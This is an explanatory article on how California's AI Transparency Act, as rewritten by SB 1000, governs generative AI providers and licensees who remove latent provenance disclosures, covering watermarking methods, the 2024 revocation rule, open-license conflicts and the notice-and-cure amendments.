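# Obligations of generative AI licensees under California SB 1000

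## What the AI Transparency Act requires and whom it connects

The California AI Transparency Act is a state law that requires makers of generative AI systems to embed machine-readable origin information in the images, video and audio those systems produce. Generative AI here means AI that can produce text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. The Legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942, extended it in 2025 through AB 853, and rewrote much of it in SB 1000. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect that day, less than two months after the Act became operative on August 2.

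One part of the Act covers companies that use a system they did not make. For example, a business might license an image generator and adapt it for its own products in a way that removes the embedded origin information from its pictures. Under the current text, reproduced by the news organization CalMatters (2026), a maker that knows of the change has 72 hours to either end the business's authorization or send it a notice. A business that gets the notice must repair the system or stop using it, and must tell the maker within 96 hours which it did. If it does neither or doesn't reply, the maker reports it to the Attorney General. Before SB 1000, the maker had to revoke the license.

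### The latent disclosure

Under section 22757.3(a) of the Business and Professions Code, a *covered provider*'s basic duty is to put a *latent disclosure* into the image, video and audio content that its generative AI system creates or alters. A covered provider is anyone who makes, by writing code or in any other way, a generative AI system that the public can access in California. Since SB 1000, this definition has no minimum number of users. A latent disclosure is information about the content's origin that software can read but a person does not see or hear.

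The Act no longer defines "latent". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, lists the old definition, "present but not manifest", among the deletions. That definition still seems the natural reading. SB 1000 also dropped the duty to offer users a *manifest disclosure*, a label that a person can readily perceive, so only the latent kind remains.

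The Act's definition of a generative AI system includes text generators, but its duties cover only images, video, audio and mixtures of them, as TechInformed noted when the Act took effect. LexBlog attributes this gap to the removal of the word "text" from the operative provisions. An illustration that a chatbot makes for an essay therefore needs a mark in California, but the essay itself does not. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, goes further and calls for a watermark even in plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

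The disclosure must convey the following, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

- the name of the covered provider;
- the name and version of the system;
- the time and date of the content's creation or alteration;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created the content or altered it;
- from January 1, 2029, whether the system's primary function is assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for someone who cannot speak.

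SB 1000 added the distinction between creating and altering content. A model creates a portrait when it generates the whole image, and alters a photograph when it replaces the background. The disclosure has no field for a licensee's name, so a shop that sells pictures from a licensed generator passes on the name of the generator's maker, whatever else it chooses to add. The Act does not explain what the unique identifier should identify. It could be a file, a request or a system.

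The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with the provider's verification tool, and comply or interoperate with widely recognized industry standards, though the Act names none. In a statement to the committee, Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, explained that the standards requirement was added because the 2025 amendments oblige large online platforms to read origin data only if it follows adopted standards. A provider could therefore have met the old marking duty with a private format that platforms did not have to read.

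These requirements apply "to the extent it is technically feasible". In the earlier text, those words qualified the information that the disclosure conveyed. SB 1000 moved them to the start of the subdivision, where on the most natural reading they also qualify durability. They probably have to, because few providers could otherwise be confident of passing the durability test. The committee's analysis describes watermarking as a technology in its infancy and notes that screenshots, file compression and image editors can remove a mark fairly easily.

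The Act neither defines feasibility nor adjusts it for size, so it is less clear whose abilities count when a large laboratory can do things that a two-person studio cannot. The earlier text had "technically feasible and reasonable", and the removal of "reasonable" weakens any argument based on cost. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, expressly lets providers consider implementation costs.

A system that makes only a *minor modification* to a picture or recording need not mark it. The Act counts these changes as minor: changes to brightness, contrast or color; sharpening; saturating; file resizing; scaling; cropping; file format conversion; and denoising and removal of background noise in audio. An AI photo app therefore owes no disclosure for cropping and brightening a picture, but it does owe one for removing a stranger from it. The grammar leaves it uncertain whether "denoising" covers grainy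 photographs or only sound. The term covers only changes that a system makes to content, so it does not cover a licensee's small adjustment to a model that destroys the disclosure.

The Act does not apply to products that provide exclusively video games without user-generated content. This exemption used to cover television, streaming, film and interactive experiences too, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) points out, so media companies that relied on it need to check whether the Act now applies to them. Systems whose primary function is assistive technology are exempt until January 1, 2029.

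### The disclosure verification tool

Each covered provider must offer a free *disclosure verification tool* that lets anyone upload a file or paste a link to check whether the provider's system created or altered the content. The tool reports any *provenance data* it finds that could not reasonably be tied to a particular user. Provenance data is information about a file's origin and modification history, in a format that follows or works with widely adopted standards. The tool must withhold personal information unless the person concerned has expressly consented. Other software must be able to call the tool without going through the provider's website. A provider may limit access for security reasons or to prevent malicious misuse. It may also direct users to a suitable third-party tool instead of building its own, which should help small providers.

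The tool only has to detect content from its own provider's system. If it finds nothing, the picture may have come from a camera or another company's generator, or the mark may be missing, as with the modified generator in the opening example. Writing about the European code, the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news media, observes that fact-checkers must currently upload an image to each provider's system in turn (IPTC, 2026). That code commits its signatories to a shared solution by February 2, 2027, but California has set no such date.

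### How a disclosure gets into a file

The Act lets the provider choose the technique. This choice matters to licensees because techniques rely on different parts of a system, and a licensee may receive, change or leave out any of those parts.

**Signed metadata.** Metadata is information about a file, such as the date of a photograph and the camera that took it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, maintains a standard for digitally signed metadata. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes the steps for an AI-generated picture. Software writes statements, called assertions, which record that a tool created the picture, along with the tool's name and version and the time. A standard code marks the picture as made entirely by a trained model, and another marks a photograph that a model has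 enhanced. One assertion ties the record to the file through a hash, a short value calculated from the data that changes if the data change. The software then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which can be stored inside the file or in a separate file beside it.

These entries match much of the Act's list, and the standard allows custom fields, such as an identifier for the picture. The signature exposes tampering but does not prevent someone from removing the manifest, so signed metadata satisfies the "tamper with" part of the Act's durability test much better than the "remove" part.

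The model does not have to take part in any of this. Under the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a hardware or software component called a "claim generator" assembles the manifest. The 2026 paper also provides for a program that calls an AI tool, receives a picture without a manifest, and then labels it as AI-generated.

**A watermark on the finished output.** An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to the content that are too slight to notice. Usually a second program adds it after the model has generated the content. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, describe this as the industry's preferred method, partly because it works with any model. They tested a 64-bit watermark of this kind on pictures from a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. After simulated edits, including compression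 and geometric changes, the detector still read 97.8 percent of the bits correctly on average, while guessing would get about half. This is better than the committee's remarks on compression would suggest, though simulated user edits are a less demanding test than a determined attempt to remove the watermark. The method offers much less protection when people run the model on their own machines, because, according to the paper, a user can bypass the watermark by removing a single line of code.

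Other methods alter the generation process itself, for example by embedding a pattern in the random noise a diffusion model starts from. These methods also depend on the code that runs the model.

**Watermarks trained into the model.** A developer can instead train the model to include the mark in its ordinary output. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes the best-known example, Stable Signature. Stable Signature's developers further trained an image model's decoder, the component that turns a compressed internal representation into pixels, until a detector could read a chosen binary key from each picture. Rebuffi and colleagues train the mark into either the decoder or the generating model. In both cases the mark is in the *weights*, the numerical values a model learns in training, so there is no separate marking step to switch off.

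But further training changes the weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) measured the effect on a watermark in text models, using a detector set to wrongly flag 5 percent of unmarked text. The detector caught 70 percent of marked text after 300 steps of further training and only 37 percent after 1,500, and the best competing methods did worse. The Act does not cover text alone, and watermarks in image models may survive further training better or worse than this. Still, the result makes it plausible that a licensee could unintentionally remove a learned watermark.

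Relying on a learned watermark alone creates another problem. In the method of Rebuffi and colleagues, the model embeds the same fixed message in every image. That message can identify the model or link to a web page about it, but it cannot record when a particular image was created, which the Act requires. The provider would need another way to record the date and time, and signed metadata would be the simplest.

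Signatories of the European code also combine techniques, applying both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, video and audio as long as no single technique is good enough. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria for the metadata. California does not require both layers, but a provider that wants a detailed record and a durable mark may well use both, and many will do so for Europe anyway. About 190 companies and organizations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), three of the experts who led the code's drafting call its marking rules aligned with California's. The Act's own text gives the effective date as August 2.

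| Technique | Part of the system it depends on | How a licensee can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The software that writes the manifest, and a signing key | Runs the model with its own software and no key |
| Watermark on the finished output | A separate program that runs after the model | Leaves that program out |
| Learned watermark | The weights of the model or its decoder | Trains the model further, or swaps the decoder |

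The Act leaves unclear whether a licensee has "modified" the generative AI system if it leaves out a marking program but does not change the model. The Act defines the system as "an artificial intelligence" that can generate synthetic content, and does not mention the software around it. The better reading is probably that the system includes the marking software, because if only changes to the weights counted, the licensee rule would not cover the watermarking method that industry mostly uses. A licensee could still argue for the narrower reading.

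### From model maker to end user

For example, a company might train an image generator and open it to the public in California. The company is the model maker and a covered provider. It licenses the generator to a design studio, which fine-tunes it on photographs of furniture so that it draws sofas well. *Fine-tuning* is training an existing model further on new data to change what it produces. The studio is a fine-tuner and a *licensee*, the Act's word for a third party to which a covered provider licenses its system. The studio may also be a covered provider if the public can use its version.

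A furniture chain then builds the studio's version into a shopping app. A business that offers a product or service built on someone else's system is a *deployer*. The Act does not use the word, and European law defines it more broadly to include any organization using an AI system under its own authority. Whether the chain is also a licensee under the Act depends on who licensed what to it.

The customer who asks the app for a picture of a sofa in her living room is the end user. The Act gives her the verification tool and no marking duties. She might still be barred from removing the mark, because the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which announced the signing of SB 1000 and other bills, also lists a prohibition on deleting digital watermarks.

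The maker might also publish the generator's weights for others to download and run on their own machines, which would make it an *open-weight model*. A *hosting platform* is a website or application that lets California residents download a system's weights or source code, whether or not it charges. Starting on January 1, 2027, AB 853, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), bars hosting platforms from knowingly offering a system that does not place the required disclosures. From the same date, large online platforms, such as social networks and search engines with more than two million monthly users, must check the content they distribute for standard-compliant provenance data and show users what they find.

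If the maker adds signed metadata on its own servers and sends the studio only the weights, the studio's sofa images will carry no manifest unless the studio sets up the signing software itself. If the maker instead relied on a learned watermark, fine-tuning on furniture photographs may have removed it. In either case, the customer can post her picture to a social network whose software finds no provenance data to display, and the maker may never find out, since the Act does not require covered providers to monitor their licensees.

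## The 2024 rule: a contract clause and revocation within 96 hours

Under the 2024 law, a covered provider that learned a licensee had disabled the latent disclosure had to revoke the license. The rule was in section 22757.3(c), which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) added to the Business and Professions Code. It had three parts:

1. The provider had to put a term in its contract obliging the licensee to keep the system able to include the latent disclosure.
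2. If the provider knew that a licensee had modified the system so that it was "no longer capable of including" that disclosure, the provider had to revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering what the licensee had done.
3. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

The rule protected only the latent disclosure. A licensee could remove the option of a manifest disclosure without putting its license at risk.

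The provider had to revoke the license only if the licensee's system could no longer include the disclosure. A licensee that switched off the marking program but kept it installed arguably still had a capable system, so the provider had no duty to revoke. A court might well have rejected that argument, since the pictures would still have been unmarked.

The 96 hours included nights and weekends. A provider that found out at 9 a.m. on a Thursday had until 9 a.m. on Monday. The law did not specify whether a tip from a competitor or a single unmarked picture counted as finding out.

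### From 72 hours to 96

The bill's earlier drafts help a little with that question. The draft of May 16, 2024, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in its analysis that June, would have required providers to adopt "reasonable procedures to prevent downstream use" of their systems without the disclosure. It would also have required them to end a licensee's access when they had "reason to believe" that it had removed a disclosure. The committee's amendments replaced these requirements with the contract term and a duty to revoke access within 72 hours, which applied only if the provider knew of the modification. Since legislators dropped "reason to believe", suspicion alone probably did not start the revocation period.

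The bill's July 3 and August 19 drafts still set the deadline at 72 hours. Its amendment history lists only one later amendment, on August 23, so the deadline must have changed to 96 hours then. Other changes between the August 19 draft and the final text also favored companies, adding the original, broad exemption for entertainment products and letting providers limit access to their detection tools for security reasons. The extra day was probably a concession too. In June, the bill's opponents had included the trade groups TechNet and NetChoice and the California Chamber of Commerce.

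The committee's 2024 analysis also explains why the Legislature relied on licenses. Lawmakers could have required a disclosure that nobody can remove, but open-source software has to be freely alterable. Under the contract approach, a licensee could still remove the disclosure but would lose its license if the provider found out. The committee called this "a relatively light touch" and suggested considering a similar approach in other AI bills. In discussing open source, the committee did not address whether a provider can revoke an open license.

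### What each side risked

A provider that broke the rule owed a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue for it, and a winning plaintiff also recovered attorney's fees and costs. Jones Day's *California Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes fines of "up to" $5,000, but the statute set a fixed amount. A provider that left a license in place for ten days past the deadline would have owed $50,000 plus fees, and a large licensing deal could be worth more than that.

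The licensee risked less. The same officials could sue it only if it kept using the system after the provider had revoked the license, and they could seek only an injunction and reasonable attorney's fees and costs. Removing the disclosure broke the licensee's contract, which was up to the provider to enforce, but the Act set no penalty for the removal itself. A licensee that had sold unmarked pictures for months would therefore have owed the state nothing if it stopped on the day of the revocation.

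The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) did not amend section 22757.3, so the licensee rule kept its 2024 wording, including the 96-hour deadline. The bill did amend the penalty section, imposing the $5,000 penalty on "a violator" instead of "a covered provider that violates this chapter". It kept the provision for a separate suit against licensees for an injunction and fees.

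The $5,000 penalty probably did not apply to licensees. Taken alone, "a violator" includes a licensee that keeps using a system after revocation, so a prosecutor could have sought the penalty from one. But the Legislature needed a broader word because AB 853 created new duties for online platforms, hosting platforms and camera makers. The general penalty also came with attorney's fees, so a separate right to fees from licensees would have added little if they already owed the penalty. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists providers, large platforms and device manufacturers as the parties facing penalties, but not licensees.

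### Gaps in the rule

The rule applied only where the provider's system had over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post from August 2026, estimates that this covered "maybe a dozen companies". A licensee's duty to stop depended on a revocation by one of those companies, so a business that licensed its image generator from a smaller maker could remove the disclosure without consequence under the Act. The May 2024 draft had averaged users over the preceding 12 months. The final text dropped the averaging, which left unclear how to treat a provider whose traffic moved above and below a million.

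The licensee also had no right to keep its license by repairing the system. The design studio in the earlier example might accidentally destroy a learned watermark through fine-tuning. If the maker discovered this on Thursday morning and the studio restored the watermark on Friday, the maker still seemed to have to revoke the license by Monday. The maker could have argued that the repair ended this duty, because the duty applied only while the system "is no longer capable" of including the disclosure. But a maker facing penalties of $5,000 a day had little reason to test that argument, since nothing in the rule stopped it from revoking the license and then granting a new one.

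The penalties also gave the provider a reason to revoke in doubtful cases, because it risked a suit by the state if it waited. The rule gave the licensee no chance to respond before the license was revoked. A licensee that had done nothing wrong could still have sued for breach of contract, if its contract allowed that. It could also have argued that the Act did not require it to stop using the system, because that duty applied only when a license was revoked for removing the disclosure.

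Finally, the licensee only had to "cease using" the system. If the studio had already given its modified version to a furniture chain, the rule did not expressly require anyone to recall that copy.

### Licenses that cannot be revoked

The rule depended on a provider being able to revoke a license. A company that negotiates its own contracts can reserve that right, but some widely used open licenses, including Apache 2.0, rule it out. Under section 2 of the *Apache License 2.0*, as listed in SPDX's standard catalog of software licenses, each contributor grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license". The grant includes the right to prepare derivative works, such as modified versions.

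Suppose a covered provider had released an image generator under Apache 2.0 and then learned that a company had removed the watermarking from its copy. The provider would already have breached the Act, because Apache 2.0 has no term requiring users to keep a disclosure. It would then have had 96 hours to revoke a license it had promised never to revoke. The Act excused providers from parts of the marking duty that were not technically feasible, but it had no similar exception for revocation.

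If the provider had sent a revocation notice anyway, the company could have replied that the notice had no legal effect. It is uncertain whether a court would have let the statute override the license. A provider could have avoided the problem by adding its own terms before release, but then it would not have been offering plain Apache 2.0. Anyone who already had a copy under the old terms could have kept relying on them.

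This objection became prominent in June 2026, while the Legislature was considering SB 1000. Someone had probably raised it with lawmakers before then, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its June 16 hearing says that the bill already updated the licensing language for "compatibility with common licensing practices". On June 23, Margaret Tucker of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, announced that the company had joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking for amendments. Tucker wrote that open-source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that developers can safely build on each other's code. Tucker was objecting to the SB 1000 draft, but the objection also applied to the 2024 law, which made revocation mandatory too.

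The coalition also argued that mandatory revocation was unnecessary because the law already covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. This argument was weak against the 2024 rule, which did not cover developers with a million monthly users or fewer, but much stronger against SB 1000, which removed that threshold. As an alternative, the coalition pointed to the European code of practice, which it said requires open-source developers only to describe best practices to downstream users in their documentation.

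Kühn (2026) published a rebuttal, *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, on July 3 for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free and open-source software. Kühn argues that the dispute is moot because none of the generative AI systems in wide public use is open source, and points out that GitHub named no system that the law would affect. This argument fits services that run on a company's own servers, but it does not address a downloadable image model under Apache 2.0.

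Kühn accepts that permissive licenses such as MIT, which let people reuse code with few conditions, are irrevocable. The proposed solution is to add a term, since these licenses allow a distributor to impose further conditions. That works for a new release if the provider plans ahead, but it does not help with copies people already have under the license without the added term.

The GNU General Public License (GPL), by contrast, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same license, and it terminates when a user breaks its terms. Kühn therefore sees no basic conflict between the GPL and a law that requires termination. But an unnamed reader who replied to the Software Freedom Conservancy on social media pointed out that open-source licenses permit modification. A licensee that removes a watermark has broken no term of the license, so a provider that terminated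 the license would be in breach. That seems right for the GPL as it stands. If a court did find a conflict, Kühn's fallback is to add to the GPL's section on additional terms.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, sided with the Conservancy in a letter of August 17 to Senator Becker. It defended termination as the only tool available to stop a licensee from operating an unmarked system indefinitely. It argued that if only some AI content carries marks, the public will learn that the marks are unreliable. This is a good argument for having some remedy against licensees, but it does not show that a provider can revoke an irrevocable license. For models already released under one, GitHub had the stronger argument.

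### Two months in operation

SB 942 was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but AB 853, which Governor Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, delayed it to August 2, 2026. The 96-hour rule was in effect for 59 days, until SB 1000 replaced it on September 30.

Law firms had to advise clients on a rule that might soon change. Morgan Lewis published its alert on August 3, the day after the Act became operative. The alert described the contract term and the 96-hour deadline, and told companies that develop or license systems with large user bases to evaluate their compliance strategies immediately. It also advised companies to check the status of SB 1000 before starting or updating a compliance program, which was sensible because a provider that rewrote its contracts in August might have had to rewrite them again in October. SB 1000 was already on the Assembly's list of bills awaiting a final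 vote as of August 10, according to TechInformed.

Compliancehub.wiki, a compliance website and not a law firm, gave more detailed advice. It recommended that providers treat the deadline like an incident response, with a channel for reports about licensees, a record of when the provider learned of a problem, and a revocation procedure approved in advance. It also recommended including a right of immediate suspension in every license, because negotiating one after discovering a problem would take longer than 96 hours. The site assumed that the 96 hours began when the provider first knew of a problem, with no extra time to investigate. That was the safe assumption, though the Legislature's decision to drop "reason to believe" suggests that providers had somewhat more room.

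No revocation or lawsuit under the 96-hour rule is publicly known. WITNESS wrote in August that it already saw licensees removing disclosures, but it did not name any. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often providers used the rule, because the Act did not require them to report revocations to the state or the public.

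## How the Legislature rewrote the rule in 2026

Senator Becker introduced SB 1000 on February 9, 2026, nearly six months before the 2024 rule became operative. Legislators amended the bill on March 26, June 9 and August 21. CalMatters reproduces each version with the changes marked. The early drafts still required providers to revoke the license, but gave them less time to do so. The August amendments made ending the license optional and gave the licensee a chance to fix its system.

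| Text | Provider's duty when it grants a license | Provider's duty when it learns of a violation | Licensee's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 law | Require by contract that the system stays able to include the latent disclosure | Revoke the license within 96 hours | Stop using the system after revocation |
| February 9 and March 26 | Require by contract that the system includes compliant provenance data, where technically feasible | Revoke the license within 48 hours | Stop using the system after revocation |
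| June 9 | Include license terms that require compliance, where technically feasible, and let the provider end the authorization | Terminate an identifiable licensee's authorization within 72 hours; no duty to monitor | Stop using the system or making it available after termination, including copies and modified versions |
| August 21 (final) | Notify the licensee of its obligations under the Act | Terminate an identifiable licensee's authorization or send it a notice within 72 hours; report an unresolved violation to the Attorney General; no duty to monitor | After a notice, repair the system or stop using it and making it available, and report which within 96 hours |

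### Revocation within 48 hours

The February draft cut the time for revoking a license from 96 hours to 48, and the March amendments did not change the licensee clause. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) mentioned the shorter deadline in its April analysis but gave no reason for it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations (2026) and the Senate Rules Committee (2026), in its floor analysis, repeated the description without giving a reason. In 2024 legislators had lengthened the deadline from 72 hours to 96. Under the February draft, a provider that learned of a problem at 9 a.m. on a Saturday would have had to revoke the license by 9 a.m. on Monday, so it might have had to cut off a business customer before its lawyers were back at work.

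The draft also strengthened the contract term by requiring the licensee to ensure that the system "includes provenance data" meeting the Act's criteria, to the extent technically feasible, rather than only that it could do so. Switching off the marking program would therefore have broken the contract. But the duty to revoke still arose only when the system was "no longer capable" of including the disclosure, so it would have remained unclear, as under the 2024 law, whether switching off a program that was still installed triggered that duty.

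SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users from the start. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the disclosure duties should also fall on people "who download and modify open-source systems". Someone who downloads a model, modifies it and offers the result to the public can therefore be a covered provider and owe the disclosure directly, which lets the state reach some licensees without relying on the license.

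Becker also told the committee that current provenance standards are cheap to implement compared with developing a model. That argument is stronger for a company that trains a model from scratch than for someone who spends very little to fine-tune one over a weekend.

Removing the threshold also widened the licensee rule, because small makers would now have to act against their licensees. The Senate Committee on Appropriations thought wider coverage might lead to more lawsuits. It put the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500 but did not estimate the number of cases.

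The Senate passed this version 33 to 1 on May 19, with Senator Choi voting no. At that point the Senate Rules Committee listed two supporters, Transparency Coalition.ai and ForensicVB LLC, and no opponents.

### License terms and identifiable licensees

Becker amended the bill on June 9, a week before its first Assembly hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) gave one reason for the new licensing language, compatibility with common licensing practices, but did not name those practices.

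Some of the new wording seems to fit that reason. The provider now had to put its requirements in the "terms of the license" instead of imposing them "by contract", which suits public licenses that nobody signs. It also had to "terminate" a licensee's authorization, whereas earlier texts required it to revoke the license. A public license covers everyone who uses the software, so a provider may need to shut out one user without withdrawing the license from the rest. Kühn welcomed the word "terminate" because the GPL uses it too.

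The June draft still prevented providers from using Apache 2.0. It required every license to let the provider "revoke, suspend, or terminate" the licensee's authorization, and Apache 2.0 is irrevocable.

The committee described the new 72-hour deadline as a reduction from the 96 hours in existing law, but it was a day longer than the deadline in the version the Senate had just passed. The committee did not explain the choice of 72 hours.

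A less visible change widened the rule by requiring the provider to act when a modified system "no longer complies with this chapter", even if the system could still include a disclosure. Switching off the marking program would clearly have triggered this duty. Changing a watermark so that the provider's verification tool could no longer read it probably would have too, because the Act requires the disclosure to work with that tool.

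The draft narrowed the rule in two other ways. It applied only to an "identifiable" licensee, and it relieved providers of any duty to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire" into what licensees do. The committee presented both changes as clarifications. The bill did not define "identifiable". The word probably addresses models that anyone can download, because a maker may find unmarked pictures from its model without knowing who runs the copy that made them.

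*SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* argued that these limits left people who publish weights under permissive licenses with almost nothing to do. That is right when the downloaders are anonymous. But if a company advertises which model its product uses, the model's publisher could hardly claim that it couldn't identify the company once it knew of a violation.

Finally, the June draft required a terminated licensee to stop "making available" the system as well as using it, including any copy or modified version. No analysis gives a reason for the change, but it fills a gap in the 2024 law. Under the draft, a design studio that had lost its authorization could not have kept supplying its fine-tuned version to a furniture chain. The blog post objected that a termination cannot extend to later recipients under an open license. But the requirement applied only to the terminated licensee,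 so this clause would not have stopped the furniture chain from using the copy it already had.

### What the interest groups asked for

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the June 16 hearing, contains almost no debate on SB 1000. Becker presented the bill as the product of work with industry, civil society and international authorities, including those in the EU. Lobbyist John Doherty supported it on behalf of Google and Adobe. Nobody testified against it, no committee member asked a question, and nobody mentioned licensees. The committee approved the bill 15 to 0.

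The arguments about licensees are in the letters that groups sent to the committee. TechNet, the trade group that had opposed the 2024 bill, now took a position of "support if amended". It called the recent amendments a notable improvement but complained that model developers still carried the burden of "policing downstream compliance". It asked for:

- direct compliance duties for licensees;
- a clear exemption for business-to-business uses;
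- more freedom to use operational data to maintain and improve verification tools.

The complaint about policing was somewhat overstated by then, because a provider had to act only on what it already knew. But the provider still had to judge whether a customer's modification broke the law, and would lose the customer if it decided the modification was illegal.

TechNet wanted the business-to-business exemption because providers might otherwise be liable for content that customers generate without the providers' knowledge or control. This concern is strongest when the customer runs the model on its own machines. A provider that generates the pictures on its own servers can mark all of them automatically without knowing what they show.

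Other groups wanted broad coverage. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which also took a "support if amended" position, praised the bill for making all creators of generative AI systems responsible for latent disclosures. The Center for AI and Digital Policy supported the bill outright and called removing the user threshold part of an "appropriate expansion" of the Act. Transparency Coalition.ai also supported it, but the passage the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes from its letter is about clear information for users and does not mention the threshold. None of these groups' quoted passages addresses the licensee clause.

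CITED objected to one of the bill's main changes, which was to end the duty to offer a manifest disclosure. It told the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee that visible labels are the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from, and that Washington State had just adopted a similar law that kept them. The committee's analysis cites concerns that such labels are easy to fake and could confuse users. ForensicVB added that offenders reportedly label real child abuse images as AI-generated to steer investigators away from them.

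This dispute also affected licensees. The June draft covered any modification that broke the Act, so if the duty to offer a visible-label option had survived, a licensee could have lost its authorization for removing that option.

The Legislature did not grant CITED's request to restore the manifest disclosure. CITED had also asked for a more precise list of minor modifications, and the June amendments partly met that request. They changed "resizing" to "file resizing" and "format conversions" to "file format conversions", and removed "resampling".

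### Notice and cure

On August 21 the Assembly replaced mandatory termination with a *notice-and-cure* procedure, which gives a party a fixed time to correct a breach before facing further consequences. A provider may now either terminate the licensee's authorization or send a notice. According to the Assembly floor analysis on CalMatters, the procedure addresses stakeholder concerns by "accounting for common digital licensing practices". The analysis of the June draft mentioned stakeholder concerns without this explanation.

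The phrase could refer to commercial contracts, which often let a customer fix a breach before losing the license, or to open licenses that nobody can revoke. The coalition that GitHub joined in June had publicly raised the problem with irrevocable licenses, and its campaign is the most likely cause of the rewrite, though the floor analysis does not mention it. Industry often asked for cure periods. At the June 16 hearing, TechNet's Robert Boykin had requested one in a different bill, on synthetic performers in advertisements.

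The coalition got most of what it wanted. The August text also dropped the required license terms, so a provider can use a standard license unchanged and only has to notify the licensee of its obligations when it grants the license. But the Legislature did not adopt the coalition's proposal to rely on documentation alone, so a provider that knows of a violation by an identifiable licensee still has to act.

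WITNESS asked the Legislature in an August 17 letter to keep license termination "as drafted", but the Assembly made termination optional four days later. WITNESS had argued that AB 853's rules for large platforms would not fill the gap, because they do not cover a licensee that alters the system itself. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring the provider to report to the Attorney General any licensee that neither repairs the system nor stops using it.

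WITNESS had also proposed a new license term requiring any system that crops a marked picture or converts its format to add an updated disclosure pointing back to the original. Such changes break the link between the file and its signed metadata, which WITNESS found to be one of the most common ways provenance information disappears on major platforms. The Legislature adopted neither proposal, and the August amendments deleted the paragraph on license terms that WITNESS had hoped to extend.

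The final text places direct duties on licensees, as TechNet had asked. A licensee's duties now begin when it receives a notice. In the 2024 law and every earlier draft, its only duty under the Act itself was to stop using the system after the provider had ended its license. The change shifts some work away from developers, but they must still send the notice, wait for a reply and possibly report a customer to the state. TechNet did not get the business-to-business exemption, and the limits on using data from verification tools stayed as they were in June.

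Disability Rights California asked for an exemption for audio-based assistive technology. It warned that labeling a synthetic voice could misrepresent a disabled person's own speech as artificial and reveal the disability. Becker worried that an exemption would help bad actors avoid the disclosure rules. The August text includes an exemption that runs until 2029 and prohibits providers from falsely claiming that a system qualifies.

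The floor analysis does not separately explain the reports to the Attorney General. They probably make up for the loss of mandatory termination, since without them a licensee could ignore a notice and the provider would have nothing further to do. The analysis repeats the Assembly Appropriations Committee's estimate of "potential minor costs" to the Department of Justice, but the committee made that estimate for the June draft, which had no reporting system to run.

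The amendments also deleted the provision that let the state sue a licensee for an injunction and attorney's fees. The Legislature again gave no reason, but the provision already contained an error. It cited subdivision (c) of section 22757.3 for the licensee rule, which SB 1000 had moved to subdivision (b) in February without updating the reference. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* pointed out the error in August. The Legislature could have fixed the reference by changing one letter, but it may have thought the provision unnecessary once licensees had their own duties, because the Act's general penalty applies to any "violator".

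The records differ on whether TechNet supported the final bill. CalMatters lists it as a supporter but gives no date. The final Senate floor analysis, with positions checked on August 25, lists only the Center for AI and Digital Policy, ForensicVB and Transparency Coalition.ai as supporters, and no opponents. CalMatters also lists CITED, which had asked for amendments, as a plain supporter, so its list probably doesn't separate "support" from "support if amended". TechNet's last documented position is the conditional one from June, and there is no sign that it opposed the final text.

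No committee held a hearing on the notice-and-cure procedure. The Assembly added it on the floor and passed the bill four days later. The Senate's final analysis mentions changes to licensee requirements in its opening summary but omits them from its list of Assembly amendments. These documents will give a court little help in determining what legislators meant by "identifiable" or how complete a repair must be.

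### Passage after the deadline

At the June hearing, Becker told the committee that the aim was to have the changes in place before the 2024 rules took effect in August, and Doherty warned that missing the date would "create confusion". The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 10 to 0 on July 1, and it was ready for a floor vote the next day. The Assembly then took no recorded action on it for seven weeks. The dispute over open licenses may have caused the delay, but the bill's history gives no reason. The floor analysis of the August 21 text still described the bill as an update to be made before August 2.

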